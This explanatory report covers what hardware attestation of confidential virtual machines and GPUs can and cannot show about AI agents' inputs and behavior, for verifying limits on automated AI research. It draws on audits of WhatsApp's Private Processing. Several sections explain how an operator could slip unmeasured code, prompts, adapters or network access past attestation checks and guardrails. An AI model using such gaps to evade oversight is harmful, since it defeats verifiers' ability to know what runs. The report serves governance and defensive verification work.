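# What an attested code hash cannot reveal about an AI agent's inputs and behavior

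## What a hardware attestation report contains

Hardware attestation lets someone check remotely which software a computer has loaded. A chip computes a short fingerprint of the software, puts it in a statement, and signs the statement with a key built into the hardware. The remote party compares the fingerprint with the one it expected. Cloud companies sell this mostly as a privacy feature. A customer who rents a server can confirm that it runs the right program and that the server's owner cannot read the data inside. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) proposes a second use, in which an auditor runs almost the same check to learn what a data center's machines have loaded without seeing anyone's conversations. However, the fingerprint identifies only the program and reveals little about the model, instructions and data that the program later receives.

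### A hypothetical data center

In this example, an operator has declared a data center with 10,000 GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic in AI, under an agreement that limits automated AI research. The operator may run a list of named models and sell access to them, and customers may use them to write software or answer mail. The operator may not let AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a code editor) research methods for training AI, which is the restricted research in this case. For instance, an agent might rewrite a training algorithm, launch a small training run to test the change, and keep it if the result improves. The same model on the same server could spend the next hour repairing a customer's billing system, which the agreement allows. An inspector, called the verifier, has to distinguish these two uses.

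### Hashes and protected machines

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-384, for example, returns 48 bytes whether the input is a one-line script or a whole operating system. The same input always gives the same output. Changing a single character gives an unrelated output, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second input with the same hash. A measurement is a hash of software or data, stored by the hardware or by software that was itself measured.

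A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates its contents from the machine's operator and can produce attestations. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, the processor usually does this isolation by encrypting data before writing them to memory and decrypting them only when a computation needs them.

Early TEEs protected a single, specially written program. Newer ones protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. One physical server can run many virtual machines under a supervising program called the hypervisor, which can normally read all of their memory. In a confidential virtual machine, the hypervisor still allocates memory, disk space and network access, but it can read the machine's private memory only in encrypted form. AMD's version is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX. With little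 rewriting, developers can move ordinary software into a confidential virtual machine, including an inference server, the program that runs a model on users' requests.

Cloud customers pay for the secrecy a TEE provides. In the declared data center, the operator owns the machines and chooses the software, so the TEE's signed report is more useful to the verifier than its secrecy.

### The fields of the report

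AMD's specification lays out its report byte by byte. The whole report takes up 1,184 bytes, less than a page of text.

The central field is the launch measurement, a 48-byte hash of what was in memory when the protected environment started. How much this covers depends on how the developer arranged the start-up. According to Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation*, the launch measurement in Contrast, a product for running software in confidential virtual machines, covers the kernel (the core of the operating system), the initial file system and the command line that starts the kernel. On Intel machines, the first memory pages typically hold little more than start-up firmware, and Intel (2025) notes that most of the virtual machine's code and data is loaded later.

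Intel therefore adds runtime registers, hardware-protected values that software can extend with new hashes after launch but cannot rewrite. The Linux kernel documentation lists four per confidential virtual machine. AMD's report has no equivalent fields. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes the common substitute, a virtual security chip that runs in a privileged part of the guest and has its own registers.

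Several fields give versions of the firmware, the low-level software that operates the chip. AMD tracks the versions of parts including the security processor's boot loader and operating system, the SEV-SNP firmware and the processor's microcode. The verifier needs these numbers because old firmware may contain a published flaw that lets an attacker defeat the isolation. An AMD chip also derives its signing key partly from a reported version number, and the firmware guarantees that this number never exceeds the version installed. A chip with outdated firmware therefore cannot sign as if it had been updated.

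Report data is a 64-byte field that the attested software fills. AMD's firmware copies it into the report without interpreting it. The signature shows that the guest supplied these bytes, but whether they mean anything depends on the software that wrote them.

The most common use of report data is to prove that the report is new. Otherwise an operator could collect a good report on Monday, install different software on Tuesday and keep sending Monday's report. To prevent this, the verifier sends a fresh random number, called a nonce, and the attested software places a hash of it in report data. Edgeless Systems explains that Contrast hashes the nonce together with the virtual machine's public encryption key. Including the key also ties the network connection to the machine that produced the report, so the operator cannot send one machine's report and serve the traffic from another.

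The last field is a signature over the first 672 bytes, which include everything described above, so any later change to those fields can be detected. A chain of certificates leads from AMD's root key to the key that signed the report. Intel reaches the same result in two stages. The protected part of the processor first issues a report that only the same machine can check. A separate Intel program on that machine then checks the report and signs a version that outsiders can check, called a quote.

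A few fields are easy to overlook. AMD lets the host operating system, as well as the guest, request a report about the guest. A report requested by the host has zeros in report data and a special value in the field that identifies the requester, so a verifier who checks neither field could accept a report that the guest did not request. Debug mode also matters because on Intel machines the hypervisor can read and write the private memory of a guest launched as debuggable.

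### How a runtime register works

Software never writes a value directly into a runtime register. It hands over the hash of the next component, and the hardware computes

new value = H(old value || H(component))

where H is the hash function and || means joining two strings end to end. The old value goes into every new one, so the final value depends on every component and on the order in which they loaded.

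For a toy example that is easy to check by hand, suppose H reads its input as a number and returns the remainder after division by 97, written with two digits. Three components load: a boot loader with hash 12, a kernel with hash 45 and an inference server with hash 30. The register starts at 00. Joining 00 and 12 gives 0012, whose remainder is 12. Joining 12 and 45 gives 1245, whose remainder is 81. Joining 81 and 30 gives 8130, whose remainder is 79.

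| Components in loading order | Register after each step |
|---|---|
| Boot loader (12), kernel (45), server (30) | 12, 81, **79** |
| Boot loader (12), server (30), kernel (45) | 12, 66, **49** |
| Boot loader (12), kernel (45), altered server (31) | 12, 81, **80** |
| Boot loader (12), server (30), no kernel | 12, **66** |

Reordering, altering or removing a component changes the result. This register has only 97 possible values, so an attacker could quickly find an extra component that returns it to 79. SHA-384 has 2^384 possible values, which makes that search infeasible.

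A verifier cannot tell from the final value alone which components went into it. The measured software therefore keeps a log, and the verifier applies the rule to each entry in order and checks whether the result equals the signed register. If it does, nobody has removed, added or reordered entries, and the verifier can judge them one at a time. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture keeps such a log, recording the path and hash of files that the system opens. Imamura explains that a verifier can then accept known versions of a program and reject a library with a serious known vulnerability.

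### What the verifier does with a report

In outline, the check runs as follows.

1. Send the machine a fresh random number.
2. Follow the certificates from the vendor's root key to the key that signed the report, check that the vendor has revoked none of them, and verify the signature.
3. Recompute the expected report data from the random number and compare.
4. Compare the firmware versions with the vendor's current security notices, and confirm that debug mode is off.
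5. Compare the launch measurement with its reference value, the hash that the verifier expects.
6. Replay the log, compare the result with the runtime registers, and judge the entries.

Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tested the core of this procedure on an emulated security chip. A correct, fresh report passed. When Sokolov changed a register entry representing a model file, the signature remained valid but the register no longer matched its reference value. An old report sent in reply to a new random number failed the freshness check. The check also rejected a forged record of an agent's action that Sokolov tried to attach to a genuine report. The experiment shows that the procedure's logic is consistent, but it is not evidence about the security of real chips.

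Steps 5 and 6 are only as reliable as the reference values, which are the hashes the verifier expects. The verifier needs them in advance because a hash cannot be reversed to recover the program. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the Internet Engineering Task Force's architecture for remote attestation, gives the parties standard names: the attester is the machine under examination, the verifier appraises its evidence, the relying party acts on the verdict, and the reference value provider supplies the expected hashes. The reference value provider is typically the software's developer. In the declared data center, the developer may well be the operator under inspection, and an operator who supplies both the program and its expected hash can always make them match.

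It is better for the verifier to compute the reference value from source code it has read. This works only if the build, the process that turns source code into a runnable program, is reproducible. Ordinary builds tend to pick up incidental details such as the time of day or a folder name, so two untampered builds of the same source code can have different hashes. A reproducible build fixes every input, including the compiler and all libraries, so that anyone who repeats it gets an identical file. According to Gloria Z, few projects manage this today, and it may be especially hard for inference software because so much of it is complex and closed. A common fallback is to have an outside build service sign a statement of what it built from which source, but the verifier must then trust the service.

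If the developer publishes the finished program but not the source code, the verifier can still hash the program and inspect it as best it can. If the developer publishes neither, the verifier learns only that a program with a certain hash is running. Imamura, drawing on earlier work by Hugenroth and colleagues, proposes a partial solution for secret code. The build runs inside a TEE, which then signs a report linking the hash of the source code to the measurement of the finished program. The verifier never sees the source code, but it must be able to inspect the build tool, or it would have to trust that tool without checking it.

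### The GPU's own report

Everything so far concerns the CPU, the general-purpose processor that starts the confidential virtual machine. The model runs mostly on GPUs, which have their own memory and firmware that the CPU's launch measurement does not cover. NVIDIA's H100 has a confidential computing mode with a separate chain of attestation, in which each GPU has its own identity, measures its own firmware and signs its own report.

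The verifier needs the CPU and GPU reports to be linked, because a genuine GPU report alone does not establish which virtual machine controls the GPU, and an operator could present one from a different server. Gloria Z describes a design by Tinfoil, a company that sells private AI services, in which a boot program inside the confidential virtual machine links the reports. The CPU measures this program, which fetches reports from the attached GPUs and adds the outcome to the report that the CPU signs. The verifier can then reason from the CPU's signature to the boot program, and from the boot program to particular GPUs.

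The link between the CPU and GPU also needs protection. Intel's base design has no special mechanism for trusted traffic to attached devices and leaves encryption to the guest's software, although a separate extension, TDX Connect, addresses devices. With encryption, someone who taps the link sees only scrambled data. In the declared data center, the operator would have to produce such a joined report for every server and account for all 10,000 GPUs.

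### The assumption of honest hardware

From here on, we assume that chips accurately measure what they load, signing keys stay secret, and manufacturers certify only genuine chips. These assumptions are optimistic, but they let us separate the weaknesses that better chips could fix from those that would remain on a perfect chip.

A state that runs its own data center can open the servers, probe the wiring between processor and memory, and pressure the chip's manufacturer. Gloria Z points out that anyone who obtains a signing key, or the power to certify one, can in principle produce valid reports for any measurement without having the chip.

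## What a matching code hash leaves open

A program's behavior can be written as P(x), where P is the program and x is everything it receives. A matching launch measurement identifies P but not x, so it isn't enough to predict what the program will do.

The documentation of SCONE, a tool for running programs in TEEs, includes a small demonstration program that prints the arguments and settings it receives at start-up. The program has one known measurement, but whoever controls the surrounding system can choose what it prints. In this report's terms, the arguments and settings are unmeasured inputs. An unmeasured input is anything that can change what the software does without changing the attested values.

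For many programs this matters little, because P allows only a narrow range of behavior. A payroll program given strange input still does payroll. An interpreter, a program that carries out instructions written in a language such as Python, allows a very wide range. The same measured interpreter could compute wages or train a neural network. Anjuna's *Trusting files loaded after start of enclave* points out that Python loads libraries only once it is running, so the launch measurement does not cover them.

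### Servers and training frameworks as interpreters

An inference server is similar to a Python interpreter. It loads a file of weights, the numbers that a model learned in training, and combines them with a prompt to produce text. The weights and the prompt, rather than the server's code, determine whether that text is an apology for a late parcel or a new training algorithm, just as a script determines what Python does. A training framework, the software that trains a model, depends in the same way on a script, a configuration file and data. The same framework can adapt a model to a shop's old support messages or compare new training methods.

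Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, express the response as r = f(x, s), where f is a public program, x is the user's input and s is a secret input. The hardware measures f as it loads, and f then takes in the developer's agent as s. In their system, f contains a guardrail that screens what the agent receives and produces. They deliberately leave the agent out of the measurement because developers treat their prompts as trade secrets.

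The experiments simulated three attacks. The user's check caught an altered line of guardrail code in 10 of 10 trials, and it caught a corrupted report and a changed response in 100 of 100 trials each. Replacing the agent was not among the attacks, since the design permits it. The model ran outside the protected environment, and the measured program called it, GPT-5.1, over the internet.

### One server image, three runs

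A server image is the complete package of software from which a machine starts. Suppose the verifier of the declared data center has read the source code of one image and computed the image's hash. The image accepts any weights, and three servers start from it. The launch measurement below is invented, and 79 is the final register value from the toy example with the boot loader, kernel and server.

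| | Customer support | Agent repairing a website | Agent designing optimizer experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attested** | | | |
| Launch measurement | 5e0c… | 5e0c… | 5e0c… |
| Runtime register | 79 | 79 | 79 |
| CPU and GPU firmware | current | current | current |
| Debug mode | off | off | off |
| **Not attested** | | | |
| Weights | small chat model | large coding model | large coding model |
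| Task in the prompt | answer questions about orders | find out why the checkout page fails | find an optimizer that needs fewer training steps |
| Tools | order database | code editor, command line | code editor, command line |
| Files | order history | the shop's source code | training code and old results |
| Output | replies to customers | a corrected page | a new optimizer and twelve test runs |

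An optimizer is the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training, so the last column describes restricted research. The report data would differ too, but only because of the fresh random number and each machine's own key. A verifier that checked only the attested values would pass all three.

Adding the weights to the attested values would distinguish the customer-support server from the other two, but it would not distinguish those two from each other, because they run the same model with the same tools and differ only in the task, the files and the output. The weights would also have to be added deliberately. In Sokolov's experiment, swapping the model changed a register only because Sokolov had arranged for a hash representing the model to go into it.

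*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) defines an agent's approved build almost entirely by fields from the lower half of the table: the model, the tools and a hash of the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation). A monitor compares these with the approved versions just before the model runs and refuses the request if any differ. The test was a software simulation that did not measure the program files or the host machine, which a launch measurement covers. Even this check could approve the optimizer run, because every field would still match if the approved system prompt were something like "you are a careful programmer" and the research task arrived later in a user's message.

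### What a match does establish

A match is still useful to a verifier who has reviewed the source code, because it rules out everything that P cannot do. If A is the set of inputs that P accepts, the machine's behavior must lie somewhere in

{ P(x) : x in A }

and the verifier can make this set smaller by approving only restrictive programs.

How much a match rules out depends on what the image allows, as four examples show, ordered from loosest to strictest. The first image gives the operator a command line, so a match rules out almost nothing, because the operator can install another program a minute after launch. The second only serves models but accepts any weights. If its code has no routine for updating weights and no way to start other programs, the verifier can rule out training on that machine, but not the use of an undeclared model. The third contains the hash of one approved weights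 file and will not start with any other, which also rules out undeclared models. The fourth also fixes the system prompt and offers no tools. It cannot run the optimizer agent in the table, although a human researcher could still type in questions about optimizers and use the answers elsewhere.

Each step moves part of x into P, where the hash covers it, but makes the system less flexible. The operator of the third image needs a new approval for every new model. A company that sells general access to a model cannot use the fourth image, because its customers supply their own instructions and tools.

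A reviewed program can also produce evidence about its own inputs. In the system of Jin and colleagues, f hashes the user's input together with the response and places the hash in the signed report. Users can read f's code, so they know that the hash covers the response they received. A server could record the hashes of its prompts in the same way. This evidence depends on the code having been reviewed. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), an agent with secret code can prove that something ran correctly, but attestation alone cannot convince anyone that the code has a particular safety property.

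### When a harmless change breaks the match

The three runs in the table do different work under one hash, but the hash can also change when the work stays the same. For example, if a developer corrects a spelling mistake in an error message, the server behaves as before but its measurement no longer matches.

Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004) explained in *Semantic Remote Attestation* why checking code hashes against a list of approved software scales badly on ordinary computers. Users install some patches and skip others, so the number of valid versions of a program grows exponentially with the number of patches. Twenty independent patches allow 2^20 combinations, or about a million, even if the order of installation makes no difference. The verifier's list is therefore always out of date, and users may put off security patches to keep their software on it. Haldar and colleagues considered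 the problem manageable for closed systems such as cash machines, where one party controls every update.

The declared data center is closer to the cash machines. One operator controls all the servers and could run a handful of images on 10,000 GPUs. The hard part is reviewing updates, since someone has to establish that each new version is harmless before its hash joins the list. When a security fix is urgent, either the operator runs software with a known flaw until the verifier has finished, or the verifier accepts a hash for code it has not yet read.

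### Three separate gaps

The verifier may not know the input x. This is the easiest problem to solve, because hardware or reviewed software can hash the missing items. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses separate signed statements. One identifies the weights, another fixes the private inputs before the computation starts, and a third ties the model, inputs and system prompt to the output. The hashes do not reveal the private text, but they prevent the operator from substituting a different text later.

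**Inputs with unclear meaning.** A verifier who has all of the input x may still be unable to judge it. For example, in the request "make train.py run faster without changing its results", the file could be part of a shop's sales forecast or a language model's training code, and the same change might speed up both. Model weights are even harder to judge, since nobody can tell what a model is able to do by reading billions of numbers.

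Other uses of attestation have the same limitation. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) concerns AI systems that assess funding applications. Attestation can show that the approved model ran, but a poorly trained model, or a good model given flawed criteria, would still produce poor assessments with valid attestation reports. Jin and colleagues measured the accuracy of one guardrail, the content filter Llama Guard 3. It flagged 54% of the unsafe items in their test, and 59% of the items it flagged were unsafe. A valid proof that the filter ran therefore doesn't show that the answer was safe. Jin and colleagues also warn that a developer who can read the open-source guardrail can search for ways around it.

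Researchers in AI governance treat verifying what ran and classifying it as separate tasks. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists each as an open problem. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) distinguishes three kinds of claim with different technical requirements: how much computation took place, what type of workload it was, and detailed properties of the model or its data. Its workload types separate AI from other computing and one stage of a model's life from another, such as training from deployment. All three runs in the table would count as deployment. An agent that designs optimizers uses a finished model on the server as any other user does, so a classifier for research content would have to draw much finer distinctions.

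**Changes after launch.** The launch measurement covers only the state at launch. Sadeghi and Stüble noted in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* that the security chips of the time attested only to a computer's initial state. The verifier had to assume that nobody overwrote that state afterwards, which they thought was hard to guarantee because an attacker could exploit a bug or alter memory that the operating system had moved to disk. A TEE keeps the machine's operator out of the protected memory, but it does not fix bugs in the software inside.

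AI agents change a machine's state even without an attack. A coding agent may write a script and run it later, or save notes that redirect its work the next day. The runtime registers change only if the measured software hashes the new script before running it. Jin and colleagues worry that an unmeasured agent could execute commands inside the protected environment and bypass the guardrail, and they suggest letting developers load only prompts, which cannot execute. That would work for a chatbot, but a coding agent has to run commands to be useful, so its tools would need to run on a separate machine, and the verifier would then need evidence about that machine too.

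### Two proposals from 2004

Computer scientists described most of this long before language models. In the early 2000s an industry alliance, the Trusted Computing Group, was standardizing a security chip for personal computers. With the chip, a film distributor, for example, could demand a signed report of a customer's software before sending a film. Sadeghi and Stüble feared that companies would approve only a few mainstream configurations and shut out alternatives such as Linux. They also argued that the distributor cared mainly about whether the computer had a certain property, such as keeping programs strictly separate, and little about its exact configuration.

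Their remedy, property-based attestation, adds a trusted third party. In the simplest version, it works as follows.

1. The third party examines a configuration S and signs a certificate that S has the property Q.
2. The verifier asks the computer for proof of Q and sends a fresh random number.
3. The security chip checks that the certificate is genuine, that it concerns Q, and that S equals the configuration the chip has measured.
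4. The chip signs a statement containing Q and the random number.

The verifier never learns S. After a harmless update, the third party certifies that the new configuration has the same property, and the verifier does not need to change anything. This version requires a new chip, but Sadeghi and Stüble also sketched one for existing chips that uses a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement without revealing the data behind it.

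Haldar and colleagues proposed semantic remote attestation, which replaces the certificate with a trusted virtual machine that runs the program and reports on its behavior. The virtual machine is the kind that executes a language such as Java, not a simulated computer. The verifier sends its own checking code, and the virtual machine signs the result. *Property-based Remote Attestation* (Bechtold, 2005) notes that this proposal and Sadeghi and Stüble's both hide the configuration, but Sadeghi and Stüble's does so by translating properties into configurations and back.

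Haldar and colleagues built a prototype for a file-sharing network in which computers could send each other false information. The checking code tested whether a computer announced its own network address and whether a file it offered existed. A run of 5,000 message exchanges took about ten seconds with or without the checks. They had no trusted hardware, so the chain of signatures began in the operating system. In a real deployment, the virtual machine would need ordinary attestation by hash. The verifier would therefore still have to review that one program, but could then use it to learn about many others.

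A third line of work from the same year kept using hashes but covered more of the code with them. In *Design and Implementation of a TCG-based Integrity Measurement Architecture*, Sailer, Zhang and colleagues (2004) had Linux hash all executable content before running it. But a file of weights or a prompt is not executable in the ordinary sense, even though it steers an inference server much as a script steers an interpreter.

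The main objection to property-based attestation is that someone must certify the property. Sadeghi and Stüble required both sides to trust the third party fully, left the evaluation method outside their paper's scope, and conceded that determining a configuration's properties is difficult, if not impossible, in practice. Two rival states would have to agree on a body that may read the operator's code, and both would have to accept its verdict. Even then, the certificate concerns P. If an image accepts any prompt, no honest certifier could certify that it never does restricted research. The certifier could sign a narrower claim, such as that the image loads only one approved model and records every prompt.

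Semantic attestation can also cover x, because the trusted program has access to the inputs and the running state, but it only works for properties that someone can express as a test. Whether a file exists is easy to test, and more recent work extends the range of tests. *PAL*M* (2026) attests properties of large generative models and their datasets, and Imamura's attestable audit runs automated checks on secret source code inside a TEE. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes a language model that inspects secret agent code inside a TEE and publishes a score tied to the code's hash. In these designs, the verifier no longer has to trust a person's signature, but it has to accept that the test measures the right thing. For the optimizer agent, the parties would first have to agree on a test that separates research on training methods from ordinary programming.

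## Finding settings and code that load after the measurement

A test for restricted research helps only if the verifier knows which program it is testing. After launch, a server may read dozens more files and settings before it answers its first request, and some of these can change its behavior as much as new code would. The verifier therefore needs a list of everything the machine reads in this period and must decide how to treat each item.

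### Listing what the machine reads

The procedure has four steps.

1. Follow the machine from power-on to the first request and write down everything it reads. The source code of the start-up programs gives a first list. Running a copy and recording every file, device and network connection it opens will catch items that the readers missed.
2. For each item, find out who can change it without changing an attested value.
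3. Put the item in one of three classes: the hardware measures it, measured software checks it against a measured value, or measured software treats it as hostile.
4. Alter each item on a test machine. An attested value should change, or the machine should refuse the altered item. If neither happens, the item is in the wrong class or a check is broken.

Step 3 follows a rule from *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, an account by the security company Trail of Bits of its audit of an AI service. The rule is that software must treat anything a TEE loads as potentially hostile unless it belongs to the measured start-up. The middle class extends the measurement to items that load late, because the measured software already holds each item's expected hash and rejects any item that doesn't match.

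Software that treats an item as hostile assumes that an attacker wrote it. It can ignore the item or accept only a narrow range of values. For example, leaving a server's network port unmeasured adds little risk if the server accepts only whole numbers up to 65,535 for the port.

| Item | What it can change | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel command line | Security settings, and which program starts first | Measure at launch |
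| Hardware description tables | How the operating system reaches devices and memory | Check against a measured hash |
| Environment variables (named settings that a program inherits when it starts) | Program options, and sometimes extra code | Accept only listed names and simple values |
| Launch flags (options typed after a program's name) | Which features the server offers | Commit as part of a configuration file |
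| Feature flags (switches that an operator flips remotely) | The same features, while the server runs | Remove, or limit to harmless features |
| Container images (packages of an application and its libraries) | The whole application | Check against a measured hash |
| Interpreted scripts | Anything the interpreter can do | Keep inside a measured image, or hash before running |
| Model files | The model, and in some formats extra code | Use a format without code, and check the hash |

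Two of these items are less harmless than they look because they can contain programs. The first is hardware description tables, which tell the operating system which devices exist and how to operate them. The operating system runs any programs in them as it starts, and in a virtual machine the hypervisor supplies these tables. The second is model files. Many developers used to save weights in Python's pickle format, which can contain instructions that run as the file loads. The newer safetensors format avoids this. The next section deals with the separate question of which weights a safe file contains.

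### A policy digest set at launch

AMD's attestation report has a 32-byte field called HOST_DATA, and Intel's has a 48-byte field called MRCONFIGID. The operator's software fills this field when it launches the virtual machine, and nobody can change it while the machine runs. The launch measurement does not cover the field, so an image has the same measurement whatever the field contains.

Developers use the field to commit to a policy, a file listing the containers allowed to start, along with their hashes, launch flags and environment variables. In Contrast, an Edgeless Systems product, the operator puts the policy's hash in the field and supplies the policy itself on an ordinary, unprotected disk. Three checks follow.

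1. Measured software inside the virtual machine hashes the policy it received and compares the result with the field. If they differ, it stops.
2. Before starting each container, the same software compares the request with the policy and refuses anything the policy does not allow.
3. The verifier compares the field in the signed report with the hash of a policy it has approved, and compares the launch measurement with its reference value.

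All three checks are necessary. If the verifier skips the third, the operator can choose a policy that allows everything. If the software skips the first or second, the field shows only that the operator copied an approved number into it. The verifier therefore has to review the code that performs the first two checks.

### Linux's log of files

The Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which grew out of work by Sailer and colleagues, records the files a machine actually opened, including any that a policy digest misses because the parties didn't foresee them.

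1. A program asks the Linux kernel to run or open a file.
2. The kernel looks up its IMA rules to see whether they cover this file.
3. If they do, the kernel hashes the file's contents, adds the path and hash to a log, and extends a runtime register with the new entry.
4. The program then gets the file.
5. Later, the verifier replays the log against the signed register and judges the entries, as with any other measured log.

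In the toy example from the first section, the register stood at 79 once the inference server had loaded. Suppose the server then opens a configuration file with hash 22 and a Python script with hash 58. Joining 79 and 22 gives 7922, whose remainder after division by 97 is 65. Joining 65 and 58 gives 6558, whose remainder is 59. If the operator deletes the script from the log, the verifier's replay ends at 65 while the signed register contains 59, so the verifier can detect the deletion.

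If the IMA rules don't cover the script, however, the register also ends at 65. The log then matches the register, and the verifier has no sign that a script ran. This can easily happen, because one standard set of rules covers only programs, libraries and files that the administrator account reads. Linux treats a Python script as a file that Python reads, so these rules miss any script or server configuration file that an ordinary user account opens. The verifier must therefore check that the rules themselves are measured and cover every file on its list. Even complete rules would miss environment variables and anything that arrives over the network.

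IMA also makes more work for the verifier, which has to judge log entries one by one instead of comparing the register with a single reference value. Programs start in parallel, so the order of entries varies from one boot to the next, and the final register value varies with it. In its basic mode, IMA records scripts but does not block them, so an unapproved script will already have run by the time anyone reads the log.

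### A configuration file committed through the kernel command line

The third mechanism needs no special field and no log. It works wherever the launch measurement covers the kernel command line.

1. The operator writes one configuration file with all the server's settings and computes its hash.
2. The operator adds the hash to the kernel command line and launches the virtual machine.
3. A measured start-up program reads the configuration file from an unprotected disk, hashes it, and compares the result with the command line. If they differ, the machine shuts down.
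4. The verifier, who has a copy of the file, computes the launch measurement that the image and this command line should produce, and compares it with the report.

In simplified form, the measurement is

M = H(firmware || kernel || initial file system || command line containing H(configuration))

so changing one character of the configuration changes M. The verifier has only one value to compare, but it needs a new M for every combination of image and configuration.

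### Two reviews of WhatsApp's Private Processing

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that its owner, Meta, cannot read them. Some users want an AI summary of their unread messages, but the model this requires is too large to run on a phone. Meta runs it in a service called Private Processing, which uses confidential virtual machines with AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs. The phone checks an attestation report before it sends any messages to the service.

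Meta owns the machines and writes the software, so the design has to withstand attacks by Meta's own engineers. The verifier of the declared data center can't trust the operator either. WhatsApp's users want to keep their data from the operator and the verifier wants to know what the operator runs, but a way to run unmeasured code under a valid hash defeats both aims.

*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes the audit by Trail of Bits. Six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on it in February 2025, before the launch. They had the source code and access to working machines, which they tested with altered hypervisors and data disks. They did not attempt physical attacks or examine AMD's or NVIDIA's firmware. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues: 8 high-severity, 4 medium, 4 low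 and 12 informational.

Two of the high-severity issues were unmeasured inputs. The host gave each virtual machine an unmeasured disk with settings and certificates, and one file on it set environment variables for a program that ran during start-up. Some environment variables make Linux load extra code into a program, so an engineer with access to the host could have run unapproved code while the attestation report still matched. Meta now accepts only a fixed set of variables, with values of at most 50 characters containing only letters, digits, dots, underscores and dashes.

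The other unmeasured input was the hardware description tables. A malicious hypervisor could have supplied tables that gave it access to the protected memory. Meta replaced the boot loader with one that checks the tables against an expected hash, and the launch measurement now covers that hash.

Five more high-severity issues were missing checks on evidence that was available:

- The phone did not send a random number, so a report never went out of date. An attacker who broke into one virtual machine once and took its key could have impersonated the service from then on, using ordinary hardware. Each report now includes the phone's random number.
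- The phone believed the firmware version stated in the report. Compromised firmware could have stated a newer version than the one installed. The phone now compares the stated version with the one in AMD's certificate for the signing key.
- The phone accepted measurements from a test log that nobody monitored. It now accepts only named logs.
- The virtual machines did not verify the GPUs' own reports before starting the service. They now do.
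- The phone did not check whether the processor belonged to Meta, although signing keys taken from other people's AMD chips are freely available online.

The eighth issue was that outsiders could not rebuild Meta's images from source code, which made it hard to find malicious code in them.

A low-severity issue shows why the procedure above ends with a test. Meta's software was supposed to check model and prompt files against their published hashes. When Trail of Bits altered a file, the check failed and printed an error, but the main service still started. Meta has since made the start-up stop when this check fails.

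### What stayed open

By the end of the fix reviews, Meta had resolved 16 issues, partly resolved 4 and left 8 open, all of low or informational severity. In its public summary, Trail of Bits writes that Meta patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model, which is somewhat generous because two high-severity issues are only partly resolved. Meta now publishes hashes of its processors' certificates, but outsiders cannot confirm that those processors are intact. It also builds its images from recorded source code, but outsiders cannot reproduce them. The second gap would matter more in the declared data center, since the verifier's reference values should come from source code it has read.

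One open issue concerns how Meta hashes a folder of prompts or model weights. For a folder with two files whose contents are a and b, in the order of their names, the hash is

H(H(a) || H(b))

and the names themselves do not enter it. A folder can therefore keep its hash while a file takes on a different role. In the example that Hess and colleagues give, the prompt for short conversations ends up in the place of the prompt for long ones. They recommend packing the folder into a single archive, names included, and hashing that. Their executive summary counts this issue as resolved, but the detailed fix review lists it as unresolved, with a reply from Meta that its code reviews and access controls make an attack less feasible.

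NCC Group, another security company, spent 115 person-days reviewing the same service. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) reports 21 findings, of which Meta fixed 16, left 1 unfixed and accepted the risk of 4. In one finding, the hypervisor could have attached extra network connections to the virtual machine, through which private data could leave. These connections were another unmeasured input. In another finding, an old image with known flaws stayed acceptable indefinitely. NCC Group rated this flaw medium severity, while Trail of Bits rated essentially the same flaw informational, so the severity counts of the two reviews are not comparable.

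### Prompts that only some reviewers can read

Private Processing also commits to its prompt templates, the fixed instructions into which the software inserts a user's messages. Meta sends each template's hash to Cloudflare, which signs it and adds it to a public log. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), the evidence accompanying every attestation report includes proofs of these log entries. A virtual machine loads a template only after checking the template against its proof.

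Only reviewers who sign a confidentiality agreement can read the text of the templates, so an outsider can see that a template has changed but not what instructions it contains. Bakos Lang and colleagues read the templates for long conversations, for short conversations and for the model that screens the summaries, and judged them all fit for purpose. They suggest depositing the private files with a third party, who could later determine what the machines had been running.

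This arrangement would suit the declared data center, whose operator may also want to keep its system prompts secret. The verifier could read them in confidence and then rely on the hashes. But a template fixes only the standing instructions, so the text inserted into it in each session needs its own record. Relying on the log also requires trusting Cloudflare. Meta describes it as a simple third-party log, without the linked hashes that many public logs use to reveal later changes.

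### An annotated server configuration

Suppose the operator of the declared data center submits this configuration for the servers that run its coding agents. The names are invented, but common inference servers have similar settings.

| Setting | Value | Bearing on research use |
|---|---|---|
| `port` | 8000 | None |
| `gpu_memory_share` | 0.9 | None |
| `tool_calling` | on | Some: lets the model request actions such as running a test |
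| `runtime_adapters` | on | Strong: lets the operator change the model after launch |
| `network_access` | all internal machines | Strong: lets an agent start training runs elsewhere |
| `request_log` | off | Strong: leaves no record of what the agents did |
| `max_context` | 200,000 tokens | Some: lets the model read a large body of code at once |

An adapter is a small file of extra weights that modifies a model. If the server can load adapters while it runs, checking the main weights at launch no longer establishes which model answers a request. In vLLM, the open-source inference server that Meta uses, an environment variable enables this feature. Its value, "True", would pass Meta's limits on length and characters, but the fixed list of variable names would keep the variable out.

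Network access is almost as important, because an agent that designs optimizers needs somewhere to test them. Meta removed the network interfaces from its virtual machines and sends all traffic through a few controlled channels. An operator could do the same and let coding agents reach only a code editor and a small test machine.

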